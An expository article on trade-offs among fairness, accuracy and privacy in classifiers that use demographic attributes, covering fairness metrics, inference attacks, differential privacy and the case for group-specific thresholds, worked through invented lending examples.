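# Fairness, accuracy and privacy in classifiers that use demographic data

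## How classifiers use demographic data, and how fairness, accuracy and privacy are measured

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applications to approve and those to refuse. Most modern classifiers come from machine learning, in which a computer derives the rule from past cases. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use classifiers to make or inform decisions about people, which raises concerns about fairness and privacy that researchers long studied separately. A classifier may be unfair, for example by refusing creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. It may also threaten privacy, because the data behind it, and sometimes its outputs, can expose facts that people would rather keep to themselves. Both concerns involve protected attributes, which are demographic characteristics,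 such as race, sex or age, that law or ethics treats as suspect grounds for decisions.

Classifiers work in much the same way in every field. Each person has features X, which in lending, for example, might include income, years in the current job and past missed payments. A learning algorithm uses old records that also contain the true outcome, or label Y (1 for a repaid loan, 0 for a default), to fit a model that links features to labels. For a new applicant, the model outputs a score R, often an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. The decision Ŷ is 1 if R is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

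A lender that raises the threshold turns away more people who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid. If the scores are true probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 yields the most correct decisions (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017, *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*). A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will set the threshold above 0.5.

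### Four points at which a protected attribute can enter

The most direct way to use a protected attribute, A, is as an input at decision time. A classifier that does this is called attribute-aware. Its score depends on both A and the other inputs, X, so a gap in someone's employment history could count less in one group than in another if past data support that.

An organisation can also confine the attribute to training. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes: the algorithm works on records that include A, but the classifier it produces takes only X. One way to do this is to give some training records more weight, so that each combination of group and label counts properly. Another is to add a penalty, so that training minimises

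prediction error + λ × disparity,

where a disparity is a difference between groups in some measured quantity and λ sets how much accuracy the organisation will give up to shrink it. The finished classifier is attribute-blind, and new applicants need not state their race or sex. Much of the appeal is legal, since these methods suit settings where using the attribute as a direct input might count as unlawful discrimination.

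A correction can also come after the model has produced its scores. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the trained model unchanged and add a much simpler rule that uses only the score R and the attribute A. In practice, this means group thresholds, which are score cut-offs that differ by group. Choosing the cut-offs requires past data on scores, groups and outcomes, but applying them requires only each new person's score and group. This has a privacy consequence that is easy to overlook. Even if the underlying model never received the attribute, the system as a whole is attribute-aware, so someone has to ask every applicant for the information or infer it.

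Finally, the attribute may be used only for auditing. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) describe such an arrangement, which they associate particularly with finance. A compliance team holds the full dataset, including race and sex, while the developers train models on the remaining fields. The developers ask the team how large the disparity is for each candidate model and use the answers to decide which one to deploy.

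The technical literature usually sorts fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. The survey *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pre-processing (changing the training data), in-processing (changing the learning procedure) and post-processing (changing the outputs). These categories do not determine when an organisation needs the demographic attribute. For example, the "disparate impact remover" is a pre-processing method that alters feature values to weaken their link with the attribute. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) applies it to test data as well as training data. If the alteration differs by group, the organisation must also know the group of every new person.

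Keeping the attribute out at all four points does not make a classifier neutral, because other features, such as a surname or postcode, can carry information about the attribute and act as proxies for it. Hardt and colleagues call these proxies "redundant encodings" and regard "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective because of them.

### Measuring accuracy and fairness

Suppose 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from each of two groups, and the lender finds out who would have repaid. Real lenders seldom learn this about people they refuse. The counts below are invented.

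| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 26 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 14 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 6 |
| Would default, refused | 32 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, Pr(Ŷ = Y). Here the lender decides correctly in 48 + 32 + 26 + 54 = 160 of 200 cases, or 80%. It counts all mistakes equally, which may not suit the task. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) gives the example of medicine, where practitioners often care more about the share of actual cases that a model detects, because a missed diagnosis can do serious harm.

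Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

The lender approves 56% of group 1 and 32% of group 2, a gap of 24 percentage points. Some authors instead report the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one, which is 0.57 here.

Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is seriously flawed for two reasons. First, it lets a lender choose borrowers carefully in one group and almost at random in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. Second, it rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. In the table, 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2 would repay, so a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would still have a 20-point gap in approval rates. The second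 objection is weaker if the labels reflect earlier unfair treatment, because matching them exactly is then a poor goal. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, call a gap between the groups' labels, such as the 20 points here, "data unfairness" and try to reduce it before training.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues propose in its place, compares people who have the same true outcome:

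Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1, equalized odds compares true positive rates, the share of applicants who get a loan among those who would repay it. These are 80% (48 of 60) in one group and 65% (26 of 40) in the other, a gap of 15 percentage points. For y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share who get a loan among those who would default. These are 20% (8 of 40) and 10% (6 of 60), a gap of 10 points. Researchers combine the two gaps into one number in different ways, so figures for "equalized odds" from different papers are not always comparable. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh define two such measures, the larger gap (15 points here) and the mean of both gaps (12.5 points).

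Equal opportunity keeps only the y = 1 half of the condition. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the rule doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default. This weaker condition usually reduces accuracy less than full equalized odds does, and it is simpler to achieve. The lender could lower the cut-off for group 2 until 32 of its 40 good borrowers get loans, which would match group 1's 80%. Full equalized odds requires matching two rates at once. One cut-off per group is often not enough for that, so Hardt and colleagues let a random draw settle some decisions.

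Accuracy parity requires the same share of correct decisions in each group, which Beretta (2019), in *The invisible power of fairness. How machine learning shapes democracy*, lists beside the other definitions:

Pr(Ŷ = Y | A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = Y | A = 2).

The invented lender passes this test exactly, with 80 correct decisions in each group. But it refuses 35% of the good borrowers in group 2 and 20% of those in group 1. Its errors in group 2 are mostly wrongful refusals, but it makes fewer wrongful approvals there than in group 1, so the total number of errors is the same.

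The criteria can also exclude one another. Write b for a group's base rate, the share of its members with Y = 1. Its approval rate is then

b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate).

Under equalized odds, the two groups have the same true and false positive rates, so the gap between their approval rates is (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates). With a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 20% and base rates 20 percentage points apart, the gap is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if good and bad borrowers have the same chance of approval, which would make the classifier useless. An organisation whose groups have different base rates therefore has to choose between equal error rates and equal approval rates.

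Equalized odds guarantees equal accuracy across groups only among people who share a label, although Hardt and colleagues write that it enforces equally high accuracy in all groups. For example, if both groups have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, the lender decides correctly for 82% of group 1 and 78% of group 2.

Hardt and colleagues call all these measures oblivious because they depend only on the joint statistics of outcome, group and decision. An auditor can therefore calculate them for a commercial system whose inner workings are secret, but still needs to know everyone's group. The auditor also cannot use them to distinguish between situations that have the same statistics but different causes.

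### Who could learn what

A person's data can be private from some parties but not others. The organisation that collects the attribute holds it in plain form and could lose it in a breach or misuse it. Hamman and colleagues describe an advertiser that shows an expensive housing advert only to high-income white people and low-income Black people. The advertiser needs data on race to target people this way. If the four combinations of race and income are equally common, both races see the advert at the same rate, so comparing those rates does not reveal the discrimination against high-income Black people.

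A second kind of observer sees only the decisions or scores, as a business partner of the lender might. The risk is attribute inference, which means working out a person's protected attribute from a model's outputs or internals. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) follows the usual set-up, in which the observer has records of other people from the same population, including their protected attributes. The observer runs these records through the classifier, trains a second model to predict the attribute from the outputs, and applies that model to the target's output. The paper's example is a mortgage model whose outputs reveal applicants' race even though race was never in the training data. Scores can reveal more than yes-or-no decisions because they are finer-grained.

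With the lender above, the observer's best simple strategy is to guess group 1 after an approval and group 2 after a refusal. This guess is right for 56 of the 100 people in group 1 and 68 of the 100 in group 2. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 62%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Researchers average over groups because plain accuracy can be high even when the observer has learned nothing. If nine people in ten belong to one group, an observer who always names that group is right 90% of the time. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by subtracting the success rate that the observer could have reached without the output.

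Someone who can query the trained model with records of their own choosing may learn about the people in its training data. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in that data. Suleymanov and colleagues define the attack as a function that takes the trained model and a record x and returns 1 for "member" or 0 for "non-member". The attack exploits models' tendency to fit their training records better than new ones. In a simple version, the attacker computes the model's loss on x, which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a cut-off. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained its model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

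Suleymanov and colleagues measure this risk separately for each subgroup of people who share both a protected attribute value and a true label, such as the good borrowers in group 2. They average the share of members and the share of non-members that the attacker classifies correctly, so 50% again means guessing. The "disparate vulnerability" is the difference between the most and the least exposed subgroups. Ferry and colleagues distinguish the black-box setting, where the attacker can only submit queries, from the white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's parameters.

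The last observer sees only audit statistics, which can reveal an individual's group even though they describe whole groups. Suppose someone obtains the approval gap for two versions of a model that differ only in their decision on one applicant. If approving that applicant moves the gap in favour of group 1, the applicant belongs to group 1. In the arrangement that Hamman and colleagues study, this observer is the lender's own development team, from whom the compliance team is meant to keep the attribute.

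### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the distribution of what an organisation releases. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training run that outputs a model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

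Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget is ε, and smaller values mean stronger protection. δ allows a small departure from the guarantee that ε sets, and when δ = 0 the guarantee is called "pure". Ferry and colleagues describe δ as the probability of a privacy failure, which is convenient but imprecise. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that a procedure can satisfy the definition without achieving the pure guarantee with probability 1 − δ.

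Organisations meet the definition of differential privacy by adding random noise. *Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues) describes one standard method, the Laplace mechanism, which scales the noise to Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the true answer. If the lender publishes the number of approvals in group 2, which is 32, one person can change it by at most 1, so the average size of the noise is 1 at ε = 1 and 1/8 at ε = 8. The ε values of separate releases add up, so two releases about the same people, each at ε = 1, have a total ε of at most 2. Training a whole model privately takes more work and is usually done with DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every training step and then adds noise.

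What do ε = 1 and ε = 8 mean for a person in the data? Kazan and colleagues express the guarantee as a limit on belief. If an observer starts with a suspicion p that someone's record is in the dataset, then under pure differential privacy the suspicion cannot rise above

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^−ε).

An observer's suspicion of 10% can rise to at most 23% at ε = 1, but to 99.7% at ε = 8, where the limit hardly constrains it. From any starting point, the observer's belief can shift by at most about 24 percentage points at ε = 1 and 96 at ε = 8.

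These limits assume an observer who has every record in the dataset except the target's. Kulynych and colleagues argue that the usual conversions from ε to risk are too pessimistic, and they cite evidence that even budgets above 10 stop practical attempts to reconstruct training data. For the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6, a standard calculation allows attribute inference to gain more than 99 percentage points over guessing. Their tighter calculation allows 52 in the worst case, and less than 0.001 for an observer inferring whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A budget of 8 therefore guarantees little by itself, though it may give substantial protection in practice.

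The guarantee covers only people whose records went into the computation, and it does not hide general facts about the population. Kazan and colleagues use the example of a study that finds smoking causes lung cancer, which changes what others believe about a smoker's health whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, a lender can protect its past borrowers with differential privacy and still produce a model whose decisions give clues about a new applicant's race. The guarantee also does not cover raw data in storage. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology replaced with a final version in 2025, warn that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee.

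Under local differential privacy, people need not trust the collector, because each person randomises their own record before handing it over. Any given report must be at most e^ε times as likely under one true value as under another. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh apply this condition to the protected attribute alone. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, Ted works through the classic version, in which people flip a coin and answer a yes-or-no question truthfully on heads and at random on tails. People whose true answer is "yes" then say "yes" 75% of the time, and people whose true answer is "no" say "yes" 25% of the time. The ratio between these is 3, which gives an ε of about 1.1.

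Fairness, accuracy and privacy are in tension because all three depend on how the same data are used. An organisation that wants to correct a gap like the lender's needs the protected attribute at some point, if only to measure the gap, but race or sex may be what people most want to keep private. Ferry and colleagues call this a "straightforward intrinsic conflict", since privacy or anti-discrimination law may forbid organisations to collect or use the attribute that many fairness methods require. Protecting the attribute can also reduce accuracy, perhaps most for the small group that the correction was supposed to help, because noise that hardly changes a statistic about ten thousand people can badly distort one about fifty. Researchers disagree about how serious the conflict is. Shaham and colleagues find that some studies report a trade-off between privacy and fairness while others report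 harmony. Suleymanov and colleagues hold that the two are not inherently opposed and that much depends on the type of model, the fairness method and how many people from each subgroup are in the training data.

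## Why knowing a person's group can reduce disparities at a lower cost in accuracy

A lender whose approval rates differ between groups can narrow the gap only by changing some decisions. If its scores are good, each change lowers expected accuracy, but some lower it much less than others. Refusing an applicant with a 51% chance of repaying hardly lowers it, whereas refusing one with a 90% chance lowers it a lot. A lender that knows each applicant's group can choose the changes that narrow the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Without that information, it has to rely on other features that differ between the groups, and may reverse decisions it had good reason to make.

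### Group thresholds as the most accurate correction

Let group 1 be the group with the higher approval rate and group 0 the other, and let p_1 and p_0 be their shares of the population. Let η be an applicant's probability of repaying, given everything the lender knows, including the group. Without a fairness limit, the most accurate threshold is 0.5, as before. Suppose the lender must keep the gap in approval rates at or below δ.

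The proof idea in Lipton and colleagues is to start from the most accurate decisions and flip the cheapest ones first. The lender can narrow the gap by refusing someone in group 1 whom it would have approved, or by approving someone in group 0 whom it would have refused. An approval is correct with probability η and a refusal with probability 1 − η, so refusing a person in group 1 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 2η − 1. Among N applicants, that one refusal also lowers group 1's approval rate by 1/(N·p_1). The accuracy lost per unit of gap closed is therefore

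p_1(2η − 1) in group 1, and p_0(1 − 2η) in group 0.

These expressions work like prices. The lender flips decisions in order of price until the gap reaches δ. If t is the price of the last flip, the lender has by then refused everyone in group 1 with a price below t and approved everyone in group 0 with a price below t. Setting each expression equal to t and solving for η gives the two cut-offs, which Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, write as a single formula:

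T_a(t) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)t / (2p_a).

The factor 2a − 1 is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, so one threshold goes up and the other comes down. No rule with the same gap can be more accurate, because any other set of flips would include one that loses more accuracy. If the gap is within the limit from the start, t = 0 and both thresholds stay at 0.5. Otherwise, the gap shrinks as t grows, so a computer can find the t that brings the gap down to the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If many people have scores exactly at a threshold, the lender may have to decide some of their cases at random.

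The smaller group's threshold moves further. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, attribute this to the need to keep shifts small where they affect many people. Reversing one decision also changes the approval rate more in a small group than in a large one, so a reversal there can still be worth making even if it reduces accuracy more.

Group thresholds are also optimal under several other limits. Lipton and colleagues show this for a limit on the ratio of approval rates, for equal false positive rates, and for a lender with a fixed number of loans to make, though the thresholds differ from case to case. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derive group thresholds for equal opportunity. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extend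 the theory to several protected attributes by treating each combination, such as older women, as a separate group. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) covers decisions with more than two possible outcomes, where the optimal rule adjusts a score for each outcome and picks the highest.

### A worked example

In this invented example, group 1 makes up 70% of loan applicants and group 0 makes up 30%. Each applicant has a score x, their true chance of repaying. Scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1, and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0. Because x is the true chance, knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve the prediction, so any benefit comes only from using the group to correct the disparity.

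With a single threshold of 0.5, the lender approves (1 − 0.5)/0.8 = 62.5% of group 1 and (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8 = 37.5% of group 0. Its chance of being right about a person is x if it approves them and 1 − x if it refuses them. In group 1, the area under 1 − x from 0.2 to 0.5 is 0.195 and the area under x from 0.5 to 1 is 0.375, so the average accuracy is (0.195 + 0.375)/0.8 = 71.25%. Accuracy is the same in group 0, which is a mirror image of group 1.

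Approval rates are equal when (1 − T_1)/0.8 = (0.8 − T_0)/0.8, so T_1 must be 0.2 higher than T_0. The formula gives a difference of t/1.4 + t/0.6 between the thresholds, so t = 0.084. The thresholds are then 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56 for group 1 and 0.5 − 0.14 = 0.36 for group 0, and the lender approves 55% of each group.

This correction reduces accuracy only slightly because it affects only people near the original threshold. In group 1, the lender now refuses the 7.5% of members who score between 0.5 and 0.56, with an average loss of 0.06 correct decisions per person. That lowers the group's accuracy by 0.45 percentage points. In group 0, it now approves the 17.5% who score between 0.36 and 0.5, with an average loss of 0.14 per person, which lowers accuracy by 2.45 points. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy falls by 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 2.45 = 1.05 points, to 70.2%.

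Now suppose the lender sees only x. Any range of scores between 0.2 and 0.8 contains the same percentage of group 0 as of group 1, so approving or refusing the people in that range changes both approval rates equally and leaves the gap unchanged. The lender can narrow the gap only by approving people who score below 0.2, all of whom belong to group 0, or by refusing people who score above 0.8, all of whom belong to group 1.

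Each of these ranges contains a quarter of its group. People below 0.2 have an average repayment chance of 10%, so approving them loses an average of 0.8 correct decisions per person, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 6 points. Refusing everyone above 0.8 would lower it by 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 14 points. Combining the two doesn't help, because refusing anyone above 0.8 loses more accuracy per unit of gap closed than approving anyone below 0.2. The best blind rule with equal approval rates therefore approves everyone above 0.5 and everyone below 0.2. It approves 62.5% of each group and is right 65.25% of the time.

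| Rule | Group 1 approved | Group 0 approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 71.25% |
| Group thresholds, gap of 10 points (0.536 and 0.416) | 58% | 48% | 70.87% |
| Group thresholds, no gap (0.56 and 0.36) | 55% | 55% | 70.2% |
| Best blind rule, gap of 10 points (above 0.5, or 0.08 to 0.2) | 62.5% | 52.5% | 68.01% |
| Best blind rule, no gap (above 0.5, or below 0.2) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 65.25% |

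With group thresholds, the first reductions in the gap barely lower accuracy. The loss rises from zero to 0.084 points of accuracy per point of gap removed, so a lender that tolerates a gap of 10 points loses only about a third as much accuracy as it would at full parity. Without the group attribute, the loss per point starts at 0.18 and rises to 0.30.

The blind rule also fails to approve applicants within a group in order of their chance of repaying. In group 0, an applicant with a 10% chance gets a loan, while another with a 45% chance does not. This violates what Lipton and colleagues call "rational ordering", the property that, within a group, people with a higher probability of a positive label should get the positive decision first. Group thresholds always have this property, because they only change how far down each group's ranking the lender goes.

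Theorem 4 in the same paper generalizes this comparison. If an attribute-aware rule and a blind rule approve the same share of each group, the blind rule is less accurate unless the two rules make the same decisions. The aware rule approves the people with the highest chances in each group, so a blind rule that approves the same number of people, but different ones, must replace some of them with people whose chances are lower. In the example, an aware rule that matched the blind rule's approval rate of 62.5% would use thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 and be right 69.75% of the time, 4.5 percentage points more often than the blind rule.

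Requiring equal approval rates does not weaken the conclusion, because a lender free to choose other rates can do even better, as the 70.2% figure shows. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, trace a simpler argument through several earlier papers: extra information cannot hurt someone who controls the rule, because they can always ignore it. This argument assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities. Estimates from small samples can be wrong, and a rule that uses the attribute then has more ways to err.

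### Hair length, admissions and public datasets

Lipton and colleagues also tested a learning algorithm that had to find such a blind rule itself. They simulated 2,000 job candidates, half of them women. Past employers had hired on work experience alone. Women had about 5 years of experience on average and men about 11, so the employers had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was greater on average among women.

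The researchers then applied a method by Zafar and colleagues that uses sex during training but not afterwards. It made the hiring rates of men and women nearly equal by giving credit for long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience therefore lost jobs they would have gotten under the old practice, and some long-haired men with little experience gained jobs. Few employers would knowingly include hair length in an algorithm's data, but any feature that differs between the sexes can have the same effect.

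A second test used about 9,000 real applications, submitted over 11 years, to a master's programme at a large US university. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a disparity by changing a quarter of the women's "admit" labels to "reject".

A model could predict an applicant's sex from the other features only slightly better than chance. The blind method changed 43 admissions to rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

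In these data, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's before any correction. The blind method could raise that figure to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% if the university gave up less than one more percentage point of accuracy.

The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets, without adding any discrimination. The protected attribute was sex in the income and credit data and marital status in the other three. In the table, "ratio" is the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% is parity. The last column gives the ratio that group thresholds reach when they are as accurate as the blind method.

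| Dataset | No correction: accuracy, ratio | Blind method: accuracy, ratio | Group thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85%, 31% | 85%, 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing | 89%, 82% | 89%, 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit default | 82%, 88% | 74%, 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee attrition | 87%, 65% | 86%, 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer attrition | 80%, 49% | 79%, 84% | 100.2% |

Group thresholds came closer to parity in every dataset, though the difference was trivial on the marketing data. On the income and credit data, the blind method left the ratio slightly worse than no correction at all, partly because the algorithm solves its fairness problem only approximately. The theory guarantees that no blind method can beat the best group thresholds, but the size of the shortfall in this table depends on which blind method the researchers chose.

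Later experiments give a better idea of how much group thresholds reduce accuracy. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from US census records, Zeng and colleagues (2024) cut the gap between groups from 13.5 percentage points to 0.8, while accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.1%. On the same dataset, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) compared correcting a finished model's probabilities with building fairness into training. Correcting the probabilities gave clearly better combinations of accuracy and fairness, partly because the specially trained model did not exactly reproduce the optimal threshold rule.

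### Why blind rules end up guessing the group

Later theory explains why the hair-length problem is so hard to avoid. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, describe the most accurate blind rule that satisfies demographic parity. For a lender that values both kinds of error equally, it approves an applicant with features x if

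η(x) ≥ 1/2 + κΔ(x),

where η(x) is the chance of repayment given x alone, κ sets the strength of the correction, and Δ(x) is proportional to

Pr(group 1 | x)/p_1 − Pr(group 0 | x)/p_0.

Δ(x) measures how strongly the features point to one group or the other. The rule therefore raises the threshold for people whose features suggest group 1 and lowers it for people whose features suggest group 0, whatever their actual group. In the worked example, Δ(x) is zero for scores between 0.2 and 0.8, so the threshold there stays at 0.5. Only group 0 has scores below 0.2. With κ = 0.15, the threshold for those applicants falls to 0.5 − 0.15/0.3 = 0, so they all get loans.

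*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with one formula for both aware and blind rules. The optimal classifier adds a group-specific correction to the expected loss of each decision. An aware rule applies the correction for the person's known group, while a blind rule averages the corrections, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each group.

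Divol and Gaucher also prove that if the features never reveal anyone's group with certainty and the most accurate blind scores violate demographic parity, then every set of blind scores that satisfies demographic parity must rank some members of the same group in the wrong order of merit. For yes-or-no decisions, they study a narrower problem, envy within a group. A rejected applicant has grounds for envy if the original rule would have approved them and the corrected rule instead approves someone from their own group whom the original rule would have refused. Under the same condition on the features, the optimal blind rule creates such envy unless its corrections only add approvals or only remove them.

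The blind rule in the worked example only adds approvals, so nobody has grounds for envy in this sense, even though the ordering is badly wrong. In the hiring simulation, women with short hair do have grounds for envy, since other women with less experience could take their places. Group thresholds never give anyone grounds to envy a member of their own group, because they preserve the ranking within each group.

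Hou and Zhang measure how group-blindness affects accuracy using t from the derivation above, the accuracy lost per unit reduction in the gap, which they write as λ. Their detailed results concern equal opportunity, where the limit α applies to the gap in true positive rates. For aware rules, λ stays below a fixed bound however strict the limit becomes. For blind rules, λ can grow in proportion to 1/α, so halving the permitted gap can double it. It cannot grow faster because λ never falls as the limit tightens, so closing a remaining gap of α loses at least λα in accuracy, and this loss cannot exceed the lender's total accuracy.

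A large λ also makes limited data more harmful, because λ multiplies the effect of errors in estimating the gap on the decision rule. A blind rule has another source of error, because it requires estimating each person's group as well as their outcome. Hou and Zhang show that if the limit is very strict and data are scarce, a blind rule that reliably meets the limit may have almost no predictive value.

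Their simulation used 1,000 records for training, another 1,000 for calibration and a limit of 8 percentage points on the gap. Under that limit, the best possible blind rule would be wrong in 26.3% of cases. Their blind method, which aims to respect the limit in 95% of runs, was wrong in 31.2%. A competing method was wrong in only 27.2%, but its gap exceeded 20 points in one run out of twenty. Much of the extra error in their method therefore came from meeting the limit reliably.

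Rules that use a person's group need enough data too. Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove that estimating the group thresholds from a finite sample can add to the usual error in estimating probabilities. Correcting scores after training is guaranteed to be optimal only if the scores themselves are optimal. Xian and Zhao cite constructed cases in which a restricted model does better with fairness built into training, but they also cite a large study on real data, by Cruz and Hardt, in which correcting the scores afterwards worked better.

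### When the attribute itself predicts the outcome

In the worked example, knowing a person's group did not help predict repayment once the score was known. When group membership does improve the prediction, as it often does, a lender that starts using it may increase the disparity at first.

In an extreme hypothetical case, two groups of equal size have identical features, but 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 repay their loans. A lender that doesn't know applicants' groups estimates a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. Whatever it decides, it is right half the time and approves both groups at the same rate. A lender that knows the groups and aims only for accuracy approves everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. It is right 60% of the time, but the gap in approval rates rises from zero to 100 percentage points.

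If the lender then accepts a limit on the gap, its best accuracy is 50% plus a tenth of the permitted gap. At a limit of 20 points it is right 52% of the time, and at full parity it is right 50% of the time, the same as the blind lender. Knowing the group gives the lender more options, including less equal ones, and a lender that seeks only accuracy will tend towards those. The limit reduces the disparity, and knowing the group only lets the lender meet the limit with less loss of accuracy.

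The attribute can also change what another feature means, in which case using it may benefit both groups. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) constructs a lending example in which ignoring the attribute harms both groups and the bank. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose two groups are the same size, and half the people in each change jobs often while the other half stay in one job. In the first group, frequent job changers have a two-thirds chance of repaying and people who stay have a one-third chance. In the second group, these chances are reversed. A bank that doesn't know the group estimates a 50% chance for everyone, so if it needs 60% to break even, it lends to nobody. A bank that knows the group can lend to the more reliable half of each, at equal approval rates. A separate model for each group can also capture such differences.

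In health care, the meaning of a feature can vary by group. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that past medical costs predict health needs better for White patients than for Black patients. They measure fairness by the difference between the groups' error rates, and ask which combinations of errors an algorithm can achieve with given inputs. If the inputs include the patient's group, the designer can set each group's error separately. Every sensible compromise between accuracy and fairness then gives the worse-off group its lowest achievable error. Adding group membership therefore reduces that group's error, whatever weight the designer puts on fairness.

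The conclusion can change if the person who cares about fairness does not control the algorithm. Liang and colleagues model a regulator who can restrict or blur the inputs, and a hospital or lender that then uses them to be as accurate as possible. The result depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced, meaning that the best algorithm for each group makes fewer errors in that group than in the other. If they are, excluding the attribute makes every regulator worse off, whether they care mostly about accuracy or equality. Inputs are not group-balanced if, for example, hospitals record data much more accurately for rich patients than for poor ones, so that even the best algorithm for the poor makes fewer errors among the rich. A regulator who cares enough about equality may then have reason to ban the attribute.

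Earlier economic work gives a reason for caution about banning the use of group identity. Liang and colleagues cite models by Lundberg and by Chan and Eyster in which organisations under such a ban use proxies in admissions instead, and the results are less efficient and less equal. Whether a given algorithm could be both fairer and more accurate is partly an empirical question, and *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides statistical tests for it.

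### The objection that equal scores should bring equal decisions

A drawback of group thresholds is that they treat people with the same chance of repaying differently. In the worked example, applicants with a 36% to 56% chance of repaying, who make up a quarter of each group, get a loan if they belong to group 0 but not if they belong to group 1. Someone in group 1 with a 50% chance could reasonably complain that the lender refused them because of their race or sex.

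Lipton and colleagues reply that blind methods also treat people differently by group, but indirectly. If the other features determine the attribute exactly, a blind rule can apply the same group thresholds without using the attribute directly. They argue that such a rule should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the attribute openly. If the features only partly reveal the group, the blind rule favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, including some who don't belong to it, at the expense of members who don't resemble it. Blind methods also give developers a reason to add features that predict the attribute but have nothing to do with the outcome, since these make the correction work better.

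This is a strong argument against blind corrections, but it doesn't fully answer the objection of the applicant in group 1. Someone who believes that equal scores must always bring equal decisions can reject both kinds of correction and keep the single threshold of 0.5, but they then have to accept the 25-point gap in approval rates. Choosing between that gap and unequal thresholds is a moral choice, and the theorems only show the trade-offs of each option.

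Whether it is fair to use different thresholds for different groups depends partly on how well the scores reflect people's qualifications. If past discrimination distorted the labels, two people with the same score may not be equally qualified, and different thresholds may correct the measurement error. If the scores are sound, using different thresholds may itself be discrimination. Lipton and colleagues accept that both situations occur and that telling them apart requires knowledge of the social and historical setting.

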